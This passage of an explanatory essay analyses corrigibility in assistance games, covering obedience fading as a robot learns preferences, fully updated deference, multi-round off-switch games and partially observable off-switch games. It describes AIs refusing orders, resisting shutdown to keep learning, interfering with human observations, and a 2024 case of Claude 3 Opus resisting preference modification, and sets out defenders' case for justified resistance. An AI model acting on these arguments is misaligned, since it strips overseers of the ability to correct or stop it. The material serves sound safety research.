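The third theorem follows from the other two. If she is rational, her latest order is the best action for every θ that the robot still considers possible, so it is also best on average. Conversely, a robot that always obeys has no autonomy advantage. Since the best robot's advantage converges to the largest possible one, that must be zero too, which means that her orders are optimal. (This direction requires the robot's prior to give some weight to the true θ.)

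A robot therefore always obeys a rational human, even once it knows θ exactly. But by then it would choose the same actions without her orders, so it is indifferent between obeying her and acting on its own, as in the off-switch game.

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that chose among 10 actions in each round, with each action described by 10 randomly drawn features. The human was noisily rational, with β = 2 in their notation, where a higher β means a noisier human (β = 0.5 in the notation used above). The robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes her past orders most probable. As it learned, it earned more than a blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the maximum autonomy advantage. Its obedience fell until it followed her orders only when they were optimal.

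The choice of estimate affects how obedient the robot is at the start. A fourth theorem shows that if any robot of this type would follow the human's first order, a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate would too, provided the designer caps the size of the estimate. The best robot can refuse a reasonable first order, because its prior may outweigh a single noisy piece of evidence. All of these robots will refuse an order that no θ could make optimal. For example, if three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the middle one is never the single best choice, so a robot would refuse it even in the first round.

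### Why a less rational human loses more, but later

A less rational human gives fewer optimal orders, so the robot eventually overrides her more often and gains more by doing so. Her orders are also weaker evidence of what she wants, so the robot takes longer to learn θ. In the simulations, the autonomy advantage rose more slowly with a less rational human but reached a higher level.

To get a sense of the timing, suppose the assistant in the mail example faces the same choice every week, and each time the user orders it either to archive or not to. The right choice is always worth 10 more than the wrong one, and the assistant starts out considering both choices equally likely to be right. Its best policy is therefore to follow the majority of her orders so far, or the latest order if they are tied.

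| Orders so far | Autonomy advantage, 80% of orders right | Autonomy advantage, 60% of orders right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| 17 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| In the limit | 2 | 4 |

Until the seventeenth order, the assistant gains more from its independence when it works for the more reliable user. After that, it gains more when it works for the less reliable one, and in the long run it refuses 40% of her orders.

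### Is it a good thing if obedience fades?

Milli and colleagues argue that a decline in deference is desirable if the robot's model is correct. The only reward in their game is the human's, so a robot that refuses a bad order gives her more of what she wants. Forcing it to obey means giving up any chance of doing better than her own decisions. They point to "Do What I Mean" software from the 1970s, which corrected programmers' mistakes by inferring what they intended.

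Even so, "Should Robots Be Obedient?" doesn't recommend building such robots yet. A robot's model of something as complex as human preferences will almost certainly contain errors, and the paper warns that the autonomy advantage can then become "rebellion regret". For now, it recommends that robots err on the side of obedience.

A robot that follows only optimal orders is no longer influenced by orders, since it would have taken the same actions if the human had said nothing. This is a stronger objection than the fact that it occasionally refuses an order. In the mail example, the assistant "obeys" the less reliable user 60% of the time, but this only measures how often she happens to agree with it. Such an AI would not be corrigible, although it could serve her interests very well.

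The human also can't easily tell a robot that has learned her preferences from one that has settled on the wrong ones, because both confidently refuse orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that, in the off-switch game, an agent overconfident about the value of its actions will be difficult to correct.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two conditions for an AI to have a reason to preserve human correction: its uncertainty about its objective must be calibrated, and it must treat human interventions as sufficiently rational signals of that objective. The best robot in Milli and colleagues' theorems meets both conditions, yet its deference still fades as evidence accumulates. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because a calibrated AI with enough good evidence should be nearly certain of its objective.

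Whether autonomy is worth the risk depends on how likely the robot is to be confidently wrong. In the mail example with orders that are right 80% of the time, the user loses 2 a week from permanent obedience if the assistant has learned what she wants. If it has confidently learned the opposite, she loses 8 a week when it refuses her orders instead of obeying them. Permanent obedience is therefore better for her if the assistant has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, which is also how often her orders are wrong. The assistant makes the same comparison when it decides whether to defer, but it uses its own probability of being wrong, which is close to zero by this stage, while a cautious designer would use a higher one.

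### Uncertainty that no evidence can remove

These results assume that the evidence eventually identifies θ. If it never does, the AI stays uncertain, and whether it keeps deferring depends on what it could still learn from a human's answer.

Some uncertainty makes no difference to the decision. In Milli and colleagues' game, a rational human with weights θ gives exactly the same orders as one with weights 2θ, so the robot cannot tell them apart however many orders it receives. But the same action is best for both, so the robot does not need to know which one it is working for. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves the general rule that information has value only if it could change the decision.

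An assistant that asks whenever it is uncertain will therefore ask too many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two other methods. One asks until its uncertainty falls below a threshold, and the other chooses questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the assistant's first answer was final, both methods gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

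Other uncertainty matters a lot, but the human's behaviour can't resolve it. Suppose the mail assistant is 80% sure that the user wants archiving, and she approves every proposal out of politeness. Archiving at once is worth 6, and so is asking, because she will say yes whether or not she wants it. Δ is therefore zero and will stay there, despite a 20% chance of a harmful mistake. If the question annoys her at all, Δ is negative.

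Deference lasts if the assistant stops learning from hints but could still learn from the user's answers. Suppose the user complains about clutter out of habit, and her complaints give no further evidence about her wishes, so the assistant's belief stays at 0.8. If her answer to a direct question would still be right 90% of the time, Δ stays at 1 until the assistant asks her.

The AI can also be certain about familiar decisions and uncertain about new ones. Suppose θ has two independent weights and everything the AI has seen depends only on the first. It has learned that this weight is 1, but its belief about the second is still a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an action that involves only the first weight, Δ is zero even with a perfect human. For an action that involves both equally, U has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so Δ is 0.083 and the AI has a reason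 to ask again. Milli and colleagues' simulation doesn't leave any weight untested, because it draws new values for all ten features in every round.

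## Many rounds, other evidence and the problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn what the human wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their model and note that an AI with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act. Most assistants have other sources. The mail assistant gets hints even when it asks the user nothing, and a more capable AI could read every message she has ever sent.

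Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this possibility to argue that uncertainty about the reward can't make a capable AI corrigible. If he is right, an AI can have a reason to resist shutdown even while it is very unsure what people want.

### Shutting down or learning first

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument with an AI that considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely to be right. These correspond to three possible values of θ. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI also believes that people's behaviour depends on which one is right. If U₂ is right, for example, people pursue their own goals, with results that are fairly good according to U₂.

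Suppose the AI comes to favour U₁, starts to optimise it, and then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. According to its model, they wouldn't do that if U₁ were right. The AI therefore rules out U₁ and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each.

Yudkowsky first allows the AI five policies. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI could achieve 10 if it knew the right utility function, and that the best outcome for one function is worth 0 under the others. A compromise between U₂ and U₃ is worth 5 under either, and people left to themselves would achieve 7.

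| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 5 |
| Switch to U₃ | 5 |
| Optimise the average of U₂ and U₃ | 5 |
| Shut down and leave the matter to people | 7 |

Shutting down is the best of these, even though people are less capable than the AI. In general, it beats optimising the average if

½ · U₂(m) + ½ · U₃(m) < ½ · U₂(v₂) + ½ · U₃(v₃)

Here m is the outcome the AI would bring about by optimising the average, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would bring about if U₂ or U₃, respectively, were right. The AI has to choose a single compromise, while people would bring about the outcome that suits whichever one is right.

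This advantage grows with the number of possibilities. If there were 1,000 equally likely utility functions with nothing in common, a guess would earn the AI 0.01 on average, and shutdown would be better as long as people did better than that. But shutdown is not always better. If the only possibilities are that paperclips are valuable or that staples are, Yudkowsky expects a universe filled with half of each to score better on average than anything people would plausibly do.

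The sixth policy in the argument is to avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as possible, and optimise whatever utility function the evidence supports. This is worth 10 if the AI is certain to learn the right function. If it would pick the right one only 80% of the time, the policy is worth 8, which is still more than 7. People had the advantage only because they knew something the AI didn't, and the AI can remove that advantage by studying them.

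Astral Codex Ten illustrates the result with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers argue that it should shut down because they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them for the colour, and when they answer red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

An AI might not even need to keep the people it learns from alive. The researcher Max Harms, writing as Raelifin, imagines an AI whose goal is to come to want what a particular person wants. It could wipe out humanity as long as it saved a record of that person's brain to study afterwards. If people shut it down, it would never reach its goal.

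### Why foresight is enough

In the earlier cases, the incentive to defer faded as evidence came in. Under the sixth policy, the AI can stop deferring before any of that evidence arrives, because a belief-state policy takes future decisions into account. In the Bellman equation, the value of staying on includes the value of every later decision, made with whatever the AI will know by then, and shutdown gives up all of those decisions. This can remove the incentive to defer even if the AI can't predict what it will conclude about θ, as long as it expects to reach a conclusion and act on it better than people would.

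Yudkowsky supports this with the earlier point that a Bayesian agent can't predict which way its belief will move. Suppose people can foresee that, after seeing all the evidence, an AI will want to run things without them. If the AI is at least as good at forecasting, it can foresee this too, so it should already act accordingly. Let T be the utility function the AI would end up with. Yudkowsky concludes on Arbital that a sufficiently advanced AI with an uncertain utility function would be exactly as corrigible as one that had T from the start.

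This comparison covers only corrigibility, and the two AIs may behave differently in other ways. When the mail assistant thinks both answers are equally likely, it waits for a hint, while an assistant that already knew the answer would archive the mail or leave it alone. Both assistants may still expect to do more good by running than by shutting down.

The same problem arises with the AI's prior and its model of the human, which determine how evidence changes its belief. If these lead the AI to the wrong T, its programmers will want to change them. By default, the AI has an incentive to prevent this, just as an AI with a fixed reward has an incentive to protect that reward.

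MIRI restated the problem in the online resources for its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, parts of which appear in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025). The institute now wishes it had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem". The task is to design an AI that learns its preferences from people without going wrong in one of these ways:

- It removes the machinery that adjusts its preferences.
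- It manipulates people, or its own observations, so that it appears to have preferences that are easy to satisfy.
- It works out what it would eventually conclude from all the evidence, acts on that at once, and ignores people who say the learning process contains a mistake.

The last of these is fully updated deference. An assistance game rules out part of the second by assumption, because θ is fixed and the robot doesn't observe its reward.

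Experiments on language models provide some evidence, but its relevance is limited. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted an attempt to modify its preferences, and says its theory had long predicted this behaviour. In the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one critic replies that later research found models of roughly equal ability that didn't resist, so capability alone doesn't explain the behaviour. Other readers doubt that agents with limited computing power will resemble ideal expected-utility maximisers. None of these models has an explicit belief about θ, so the experiments can't show what an optimal player of an assistance game would do.

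### Why hiding the answer doesn't help

Yudkowsky considers several ways designers might try to preserve deference by making the AI believe that it can't learn θ, and finds that each one removes a condition that deference needs.

The designers might make the AI believe that no observation can distinguish U₂ from U₃. But the AI agreed to shut down only because it believed that people would act differently depending on which was right, and if they would, it can learn which is right by watching them.

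Alternatively, the AI might believe that people's behaviour is ambiguous because what they do works well for both U₂ and U₃. In that case, good compromises exist, and a more capable AI could probably find better ones than people could. Shutting down would no longer have the advantage of producing an outcome suited to whichever of the two is correct.

Finally, if the AI's uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour, the AI has no reason to defer to people. Once it has learned all it can, it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, as in the earlier case of a user whose behaviour doesn't depend on θ.

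The formula for Δ shows the same tension. Δ can be positive only if the chance that she allows the action depends on θ. Her decision is then evidence about θ, and her other behaviour probably is too. The off-switch game avoids this tension only because the AI has no source of information except her decision at the switch, which it can't see without deferring. This situation would be hard to create for an assistant that works with someone every day.

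On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that a solution would need an AI that believes any conclusion it reaches about its utility function will be wrong, even after it takes this belief into account, and that people would do better. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Decision theories disagree about what the man should do, and it isn't clear that reasoning from any of them could lead an AI to accept shutdown.

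### What waiting is worth in the mail example

We can use the mail assistant to see how much evidence an AI needs before bypassing the user is worthwhile. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds, the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, each hint is right 80% of the time, and there is no penalty for asking or waiting.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ask now and obey the answer | 4 |
| Watch three hints, then decide alone | 3.96 |
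| Watch five hints, then decide alone | 4.42 |
| Watch five hints, and ask only if they split 3 to 2 | 4.68 |
| Learn for certain what she wants | 5 |

An assistant that makes the right decision with probability q earns 5 · (2q − 1) on average. The user's answer is right 90% of the time, so an assistant that follows it earns 4 on average. The majority of three unreliable hints is right almost as often, 89.6% of the time, and the majority of five is right more often, 94.2% of the time.

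Under the best plan in the table that doesn't require certainty, the assistant still sometimes asks her. Five hints split 3 to 2 in 25.6% of cases. The assistant's belief is then 0.8 or 0.2, so it has a 20% chance of being wrong if it decides alone, compared with her 10%. Asking her in these cases is worth 1 more, which adds 0.256 to the plan's value. In all other cases, the assistant's chance of being wrong is at most about 1.5%, and it doesn't let her intervene.

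The order of events makes no difference to this total. Suppose the assistant asks first and the user says "no". Its belief falls to 0.1. Switching itself off is worth 0, but if it can stay on, watch five more hints and archive only if at least four are in favour, its expected reward is 0.68. The value of future evidence can therefore give it a reason to disobey an instruction to stop, even when it is 90% sure that she doesn't want the mail archived.

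Delay and human reliability both limit the advantage of learning elsewhere first. If each hint takes a week to arrive and rewards lose 2% of their value with each week of delay, watching five hints and deciding alone is worth just under 4. If the user never errs, asking now is worth 5, which no number of hints can beat, and the best bypass plan with five hints is worth only about 4.93. An AI has a strict incentive to learn elsewhere first only if it expects the result to be better than what the user would have chosen.

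### A game with many rounds

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine how the off-switch result changes when the game continues after the human's first answer. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) In each round, the AI can act, propose a plan, do nothing, or shut itself off for good. The human can tell it to shut off but can't force it to. Both players want the highest total reward over all rounds.

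Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. The AI proposes the first action, and the human, who never errs, tells it to shut off. The AI correctly concludes that the first action is bad. If there were only one round, it would shut down. But 99 rounds remain, and as far as the AI knows, the second action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round. The AI can propose that action next and do it in all 99 rounds if she approves. This is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth 0. So the AI does nothing for the rest of the first round, stays on, and then asks about the second action.

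The AI disobeys because the human can only answer "go ahead" or "shut off", so she can't reject one proposal without also telling the AI to stop for good. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third answer, "wait", which means that the AI shouldn't take this action but should stay on. A rational human now says "shut off" only if the AI has nothing better to offer, so the AI no longer has a reason to stay on when it hears that answer. If it is certain that its remaining actions are worth exactly 0, it is indifferent between staying on and shutting off.

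This fix requires the human to know what else the AI might do. If the AI could later invent an action she has never considered, her choice of "shut off" would show only that the actions she knows about aren't worthwhile. The AI might then have a reason to stay on and look for others.

### Mistaken and costly answers

The "wait" answer also fails to protect against human error. Suppose the AI has one possible action, worth +1 or −1 per round with equal probability, and the human gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. She says "shut off" in the first of 100 rounds, which lowers the probability that the action is good to 0.1. If her errors are independent from round to round, there is a 9% chance that she approves the next two proposals, which would raise that probability to 0.9. The action would then be worth 0.8 per round on average for 98 rounds, starting with the round of the second approval.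 Asking again is therefore worth about 7 on average, so the AI ignores "shut off" and does so.

Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more errors as proposals become more complicated, because a long plan with many branches is harder to judge than a single action. They suggest asking the human only about small actions that she can judge accurately. A reader objects that small actions aren't always easy to judge, since a person asked to approve each bit that an AI sends over the internet couldn't tell what the message was for. Freedman and Gleave acknowledge that they don't know how to choose the right scale. "Make paperclips" is one action in the original game, but the AI could instead ask about building a factory or bending a single piece of wire.

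Even small questions add up if the AI asks before every action, because the number of interruptions grows in proportion to the length of the game. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The best policy would usually skip some of these questions and act while still somewhat uncertain. As noted earlier, not asking is different from disobeying, and the robot would still stop if someone told it to.

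Freedman and Gleave find the way their AI disobeys somewhat reassuring. It typically pauses, looks for more information or acts cautiously, and it is unlikely to carry out the plan that prompted the human to say "shut off". They suggest that corrigibility may "fail gracefully" and that researchers should treat it as a matter of degree. That is plausible if the AI gives the human's answer a lot of weight, but less reassuring once the AI has strong evidence from elsewhere. As in the earlier example, a mail assistant that is already 95% sure may archive despite the user's objection.

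In a comment on the post, Gleave describes assistance games and strict corrigibility as two extremes. An assistance game is meant to maximize reward, while strict corrigibility is meant to keep the AI from ever doing the wrong thing, even if its model is mistaken. He thinks a practical assistant needs some of both and that no good theory yet combines them.

### Keeping options open

An AI that expects to learn θ later also has a reason to be careful now. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* analyses this in the game described earlier, where the agent learns nothing until the human reveals the whole reward function. For example, a ride-hailing driver without a passenger doesn't know the next destination, but can wait somewhere convenient for many likely customers.

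Suppose there is a fixed probability p in each round that the human reveals θ. The best policy until then is the solution to an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · 𝔼[V*_θ(s)]

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. R̄ is the average reward under the current belief, as before. V*_θ(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s onwards if it knew θ, and the second term averages this over the possible values of θ. It is high in states from which the agent could pursue many different goals.

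Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the user wants it to delete her old mail permanently. Deletion is worth +1 a day if she wants this and −1 a day if she doesn't, and each day counts 1% less than the one before. Deleting the mail now is worth 0.6 a day on average, or 0.6 × 100 = 60 in total. If the assistant waits until it learns what she wants, it will delete the mail only if she wants it to, which is worth 80 on average from that day on. Keeping the mail is worth nothing in the meantime, so waiting is better only if the chance of learning her wishes is more than about 3% a day.

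The paper tests a related idea in two small grid worlds. One agent pursues only its stated goal, while a more cautious agent is also penalized for changing its ability to achieve 20 randomly chosen goals. After ten steps, each receives a new reward function. Across 1,000 random reward functions, the cautious agent did better in 78% of cases in a world where agents could push a crate irreversibly into a corner. It did better in 49% of cases in a world where agents could bump into a person walking back and forth, though its average score there was slightly higher than the other agent's.

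The term that gives the agent a reason to keep the user's mail also gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, because an agent that has shut down can't pursue any goal. In the paper's model, this can't lead to a conflict with the human, because the agent's actions don't affect when she reveals θ. The paper warns that in a shared environment, an agent that tries to preserve its own options may prevent people from correcting it.

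### When resistance is justified

Some defenders of assistance games accept that an optimal agent may refuse to shut down, but deny that this is a fault. If the agent considers the true θ possible and has an accurate model of the human, its judgement that shutdown would be bad for her is as reliable as its evidence. Disobeying on that basis gives her more of what she wants on average, as in Milli and colleagues' results on obedience.

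On this view, Yudkowsky's example is alarming only because none of the three utility functions is what people want. If one of them were, resisting shutdown would earn people 10 instead of 7. In *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor concedes that such an agent lacks many of the properties people want from a corrigible one. The contributor wants an AI that does good things and doesn't consider continued deference essential to that.

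Defenders also expect a well-designed agent to be patient. If it has a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them learning what people want takes only a millionth of its time. That is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the answer will double the value of everything it does afterwards. However, the agent would have to stay on for those thousand years, so patience makes its conclusions more reliable without making it easier to switch off.

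Another objection is that the argument undervalues shutdown. After switching off a faulty AI, people could repair it or build a better one instead of managing alone. If they could achieve 9.5 with a corrected successor, resistance would be worthwhile only if the original AI expected to identify the right utility function more than 95% of the time, compared with 70% in the example with no successor. An AI that is very confident in its ability to learn would still resist, but one with ordinary doubts might not.

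These replies depend on the prior and the model of the human being right. People who want corrigibility usually want it as protection in case those are wrong. Knowing that an AI will resist shutdown only when it believes it is right helps little if a faulty model would give it the same belief. Yudkowsky agrees that a good enough prior would make corrigibility unnecessary, because the AI's designers could let it improve itself at any speed and trust the result. But he wrote in 2017 that no formal proposal for such a prior had survived scrutiny.

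One contributor to *Is CIRL a promising agenda* quotes a critic who calls the uncertainty "a red herring". The critic argues that specifying a learning rule that leads to a good goal is just another form of the problem of specifying a good goal.

A more modest defence is that full updating may be a long way off. Until then, an uncertain AI asks questions and avoids irreversible actions, which gives researchers time to improve its model of people. But they also need to be able to install the improvements, and the AI has a reason to stop them if it expects a new prior to lead it away from what it now considers the right answer.

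Bayes' rule can't add a possibility that the AI has overlooked, because it only redistributes probability among the values of θ that the AI already considers. Strong enough evidence might still make the AI doubt the model itself. Suppose it thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that frightened people would try to switch it off, and then saw them try. A sensible reasoner would suspect that it had overlooked a possibility.

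### Where Russell and Yudkowsky disagree

In an exchange with Yudkowsky about the argument, printed by Astral Codex Ten, Russell applies the off-switch theorem to the sixth policy itself, with "do nothing and keep observing" as the proposed action. The AI prefers to announce this plan and let the human stop it, unless it is already certain what she will decide, in which case it is indifferent. Russell also asks why anyone would object to observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

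Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. The AI can also anticipate this and protect itself in advance.

The mail example suggests that each is right under different assumptions about the human. If she never errs, asking now is worth 5, and the assistant can't do better by watching hints first. She would switch off an observing AI only if that were best for her, so the AI would have good reason to stop if she said "no". If she errs 10% of the time, five hints are enough to make bypassing her worthwhile. The AI in Yudkowsky's example must also think that its programmers are making a mistake. It expects to learn the right answer soon and achieve more than they could, so people who knew this and wanted the best outcome would tell it to wait.

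Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much is gained by having an AI learn human preferences. Critics say this only replaces the problem of writing down the right values with that of writing down the right rule for learning them. Russell compares this to finding the square root of a number with a trillion digits. Nobody could do it in their head, but writing an algorithm and proving it correct would be real progress. Yudkowsky accepts that a suitable learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than human values themselves. But he objects that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the AI won't be any more willing to shut down just because the rule was about humans.

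Astral Codex Ten says the main disagreement is over whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell says that an AI could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior ruled out everything better, for example by assuming from the start that people want paperclips in one of three colours. He adds that even if the prior excluded the true utility function, it might include one so similar that optimising it would give people 99.9% of what they could have had. That would probably be far better than they could manage alone.

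Yudkowsky expects a much larger error. He thinks any learning rule we currently know how to write would settle on something so far from human values that optimising it would destroy everything people care about.

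## Working out what the human knows that the AI does not

In the cases so far, the AI's reason to defer was that the human knows θ. But the value of an action, U, usually depends on facts about the world as well as on what she wants, and she may know some of those facts too. An AI that is certain of θ can still be uncertain of U, and the incentive to defer depends on U.

Suppose the mail assistant has learned exactly what the user wants. Moving old mail out of the way is worth +10 to her, or −10 if she is about to need it. She needs it one week in five, for a reason the assistant can't see, such as a phone call from her accountant. If she never errs, the incentive to ask is 10 × min(0.8, 0.2) = 2, by the same formula as before. The assistant can learn θ over time because θ stays fixed, but past phone calls don't help it predict new ones if they are independent from week to week. In that case,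 the incentive to ask will still be 2 in a year.

### When each side knows something

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows and also knows θ. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player some private knowledge. The state, which covers both the world and the human's preferences, is random, and each player sees only part of it. The moves and the shared payoff are the same as in the original game, asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff, and the human is perfectly rational. The goal is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

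Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has file-deletion code that suits only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
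| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

The AI is certain about what she wants because the payoffs are common knowledge. If it always waits, she has to decide without seeing the code. Running the code is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so she stops it on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0. That earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

The best policy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to wait when the code is modern. This earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 on average. With modern code, running it at once is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth 2.5, so Δ is 2.5. With legacy code, running it is worth 1 and waiting is worth −0.5, so Δ is −1.5. Waiting is worse with legacy code because the human stops the code on the machine where it would work and allows it on the one where it wouldn't.

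So an AI that is certain of θ still defers on modern code, but on legacy code it bypasses a human who never reasons badly. The second result cannot occur in the original game.

### Who can leave the decision to whom

Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the other player's observations already reveal. Their Proposition 4.3 covers both directions:

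- If the AI's observations are redundant, some optimal pair of policies has the AI always waiting.
- If the human's observations are redundant, some optimal pair has the AI never waiting.

The first part follows from comparing the game with one in which the AI sees exactly what the human sees. The extra information can't lower the best achievable payoff, and because both now know the same things, the human can achieve that payoff by making every decision while the AI always waits. An AI that always waits doesn't use what it sees, so the same plan earns just as much without the extra information. The original off-switch game is a special case because the AI there knows nothing that the human doesn't.

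In the file example, two players who shared all their information would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The AI could tell the human what kind of code it has and then always wait, or it could look up her version number and never wait. Both arrangements earn 2, so the shared payoff gives no reason to prefer the one in which she decides.

A human's private knowledge of the world therefore keeps an AI deferring only while the AI can't easily get the same facts elsewhere. An assistant can easily look up a version number, but the content of a phone call is harder to get unless it can listen in. Garber and colleagues expect powerful AIs to observe more than people do, because the AIs may have more sensors and compute faster. This is the same difficulty as in the previous section, but with facts about the world instead of θ.

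### Informing the human can reduce deference

The AI can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, but giving a human more information does not always make the AI defer more. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the file example that has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Human's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
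| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human can see only the first digit of her version number. She lets the code run on 2.0 and stops it on any version beginning with 1, where it would lose 0.75 on average. The AI's best policy is to wait with both types, which earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now let her see the whole number. She still stops the code on 1.0, but starts to allow it on 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average. This is a good change for type B and a bad one for type A:

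| | Δ for type A | Δ for type B |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the first digit | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She sees the full number | −1/3 | 5/3 |

With type A, waiting now lets the bad run on 1.1 go ahead and still blocks the good one on 1.0, so the AI does better by running the code itself. If it waits only with type B, the expected payoff rises to 4/3. Always waiting would earn 7/6, which is also more than before. The human gains from her new information in both cases, but she gains most when the AI asks her less often.

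### So can keeping the AI ignorant

The opposite remedy, giving the AI less information, can also fail. In another example from the same paper, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, but it may add new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are. All six combinations of skill level and bug count are equally likely.

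| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A novice accepts the help and an expert refuses it. An assistant that can distinguish "few", "some" and "many" bugs asks in the first two cases and goes ahead without asking in the third, because even an expert benefits then. This policy is perfect and has a value of 11/6. If the assistant can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few bugs, and the value falls to 5/3.

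The incentive to ask is 0.5 with some bugs and −1 with many. An assistant that can't tell which case it faces has the average incentive, −0.25, so it goes ahead without asking in both. Telling the cases apart lets it ask when asking is worthwhile, but the average incentive is still −0.25. This fits the earlier result that information can't raise the average incentive to defer when the human's policy is fixed.

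Garber and colleagues explain both examples the same way. New information lets the pair carry out the action in combinations of circumstances that they couldn't single out before. The best of these new combinations may require the AI to wait more often or less often. The researchers leave open how common such cases are in practice.

### What being asked tells her

A human who knows the AI's policy learns something when it asks. In the first file example, the AI asks only about modern code, so she can infer that the code is modern. The odd results don't depend on this inference, because in the examples so far, a human who draws no conclusion from being asked makes the same choices.

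Such a human can be worse off for knowing more, though. Garber and colleagues give her three possible situations and the AI two:

| Human's situation | AI sees A | AI sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell all three situations apart, she allows the action only in the first, and the pair earns 1/3. If she can only tell whether she is in the third, she allows it in the first two. The AI then waits when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the pair earns 1/2, so the AI would prefer her to have the vaguer information. If she understood that the AI asks only when it sees A, she would allow the action in the second situation too, and the extra detail would not lower the pair's earnings.

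*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* studies when an AI assistant has reason to interfere with what the human observes. An assistant that fully shares the human's goals may have to block some of what the human sees to signal something more important that only the assistant knows. It may also hide details from a person who makes more mistakes with complete information. In the paper's experimental model, the more private information the assistant has, the stronger its incentive to interfere.

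### A few words can reduce deference

If the AI bypasses the human because she lacks its information, letting it talk to her first seems an obvious fix. It works if the AI can report everything it sees, but a limited vocabulary can make the AI defer less than silence does. In the table below, the AI sees X, Y or Z, the human sees 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. The payoffs are those of Garber and colleagues, rescaled, with one entry raised from 1 to 1.5. (With the original entry, always waiting ties for best when there are two messages.)

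| Human sees | AI sees X | AI sees Y | AI sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, the AI does best to wait every time. The human then allows the action only when she sees 4, and the pair earns 2.5. With two messages, the AI does best to tell her whether it sees X or Y, since these call for opposite answers when she sees 1 or 2. That leaves no message for Z, so the AI acts without asking when it sees Z, and the pair earns about 3.29. If Z shared a message with X, she would make every decision, but the pair would earn only 3.25. With three messages, the AI can report everything it sees and once again wait every time, and the pair earns about 3.46.

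Garber and colleagues make X and Y rare and raise the stakes when they occur. The AI then goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it gains one extra message. Restricting what the human can tell the AI can also reduce deference.

These results hold for a single round with a rational human and no penalty for asking questions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends the game to several steps. Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing a human can matter even when it gives her a higher payoff, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. In that case, the policy with the highest payoff isn't always the one she would choose.

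### When the AI has the warning and the human has the values

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* gives a warehouse example in which asking a question lowers the payoff. The robot knows whether its next grasp is hazardous, and only the operator knows how much she minds an accident. An operator who minds accidents values a hazardous grasp at −840, because it has a 70% chance of toppling a stack (−1,000) and a 20% chance of dropping an item (−700). She values a safe grasp at 430.

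If she takes a question as a warning, the robot should ask about a hazardous grasp whenever

b > (cost of asking) / (harm avoided − cost of stepping in)

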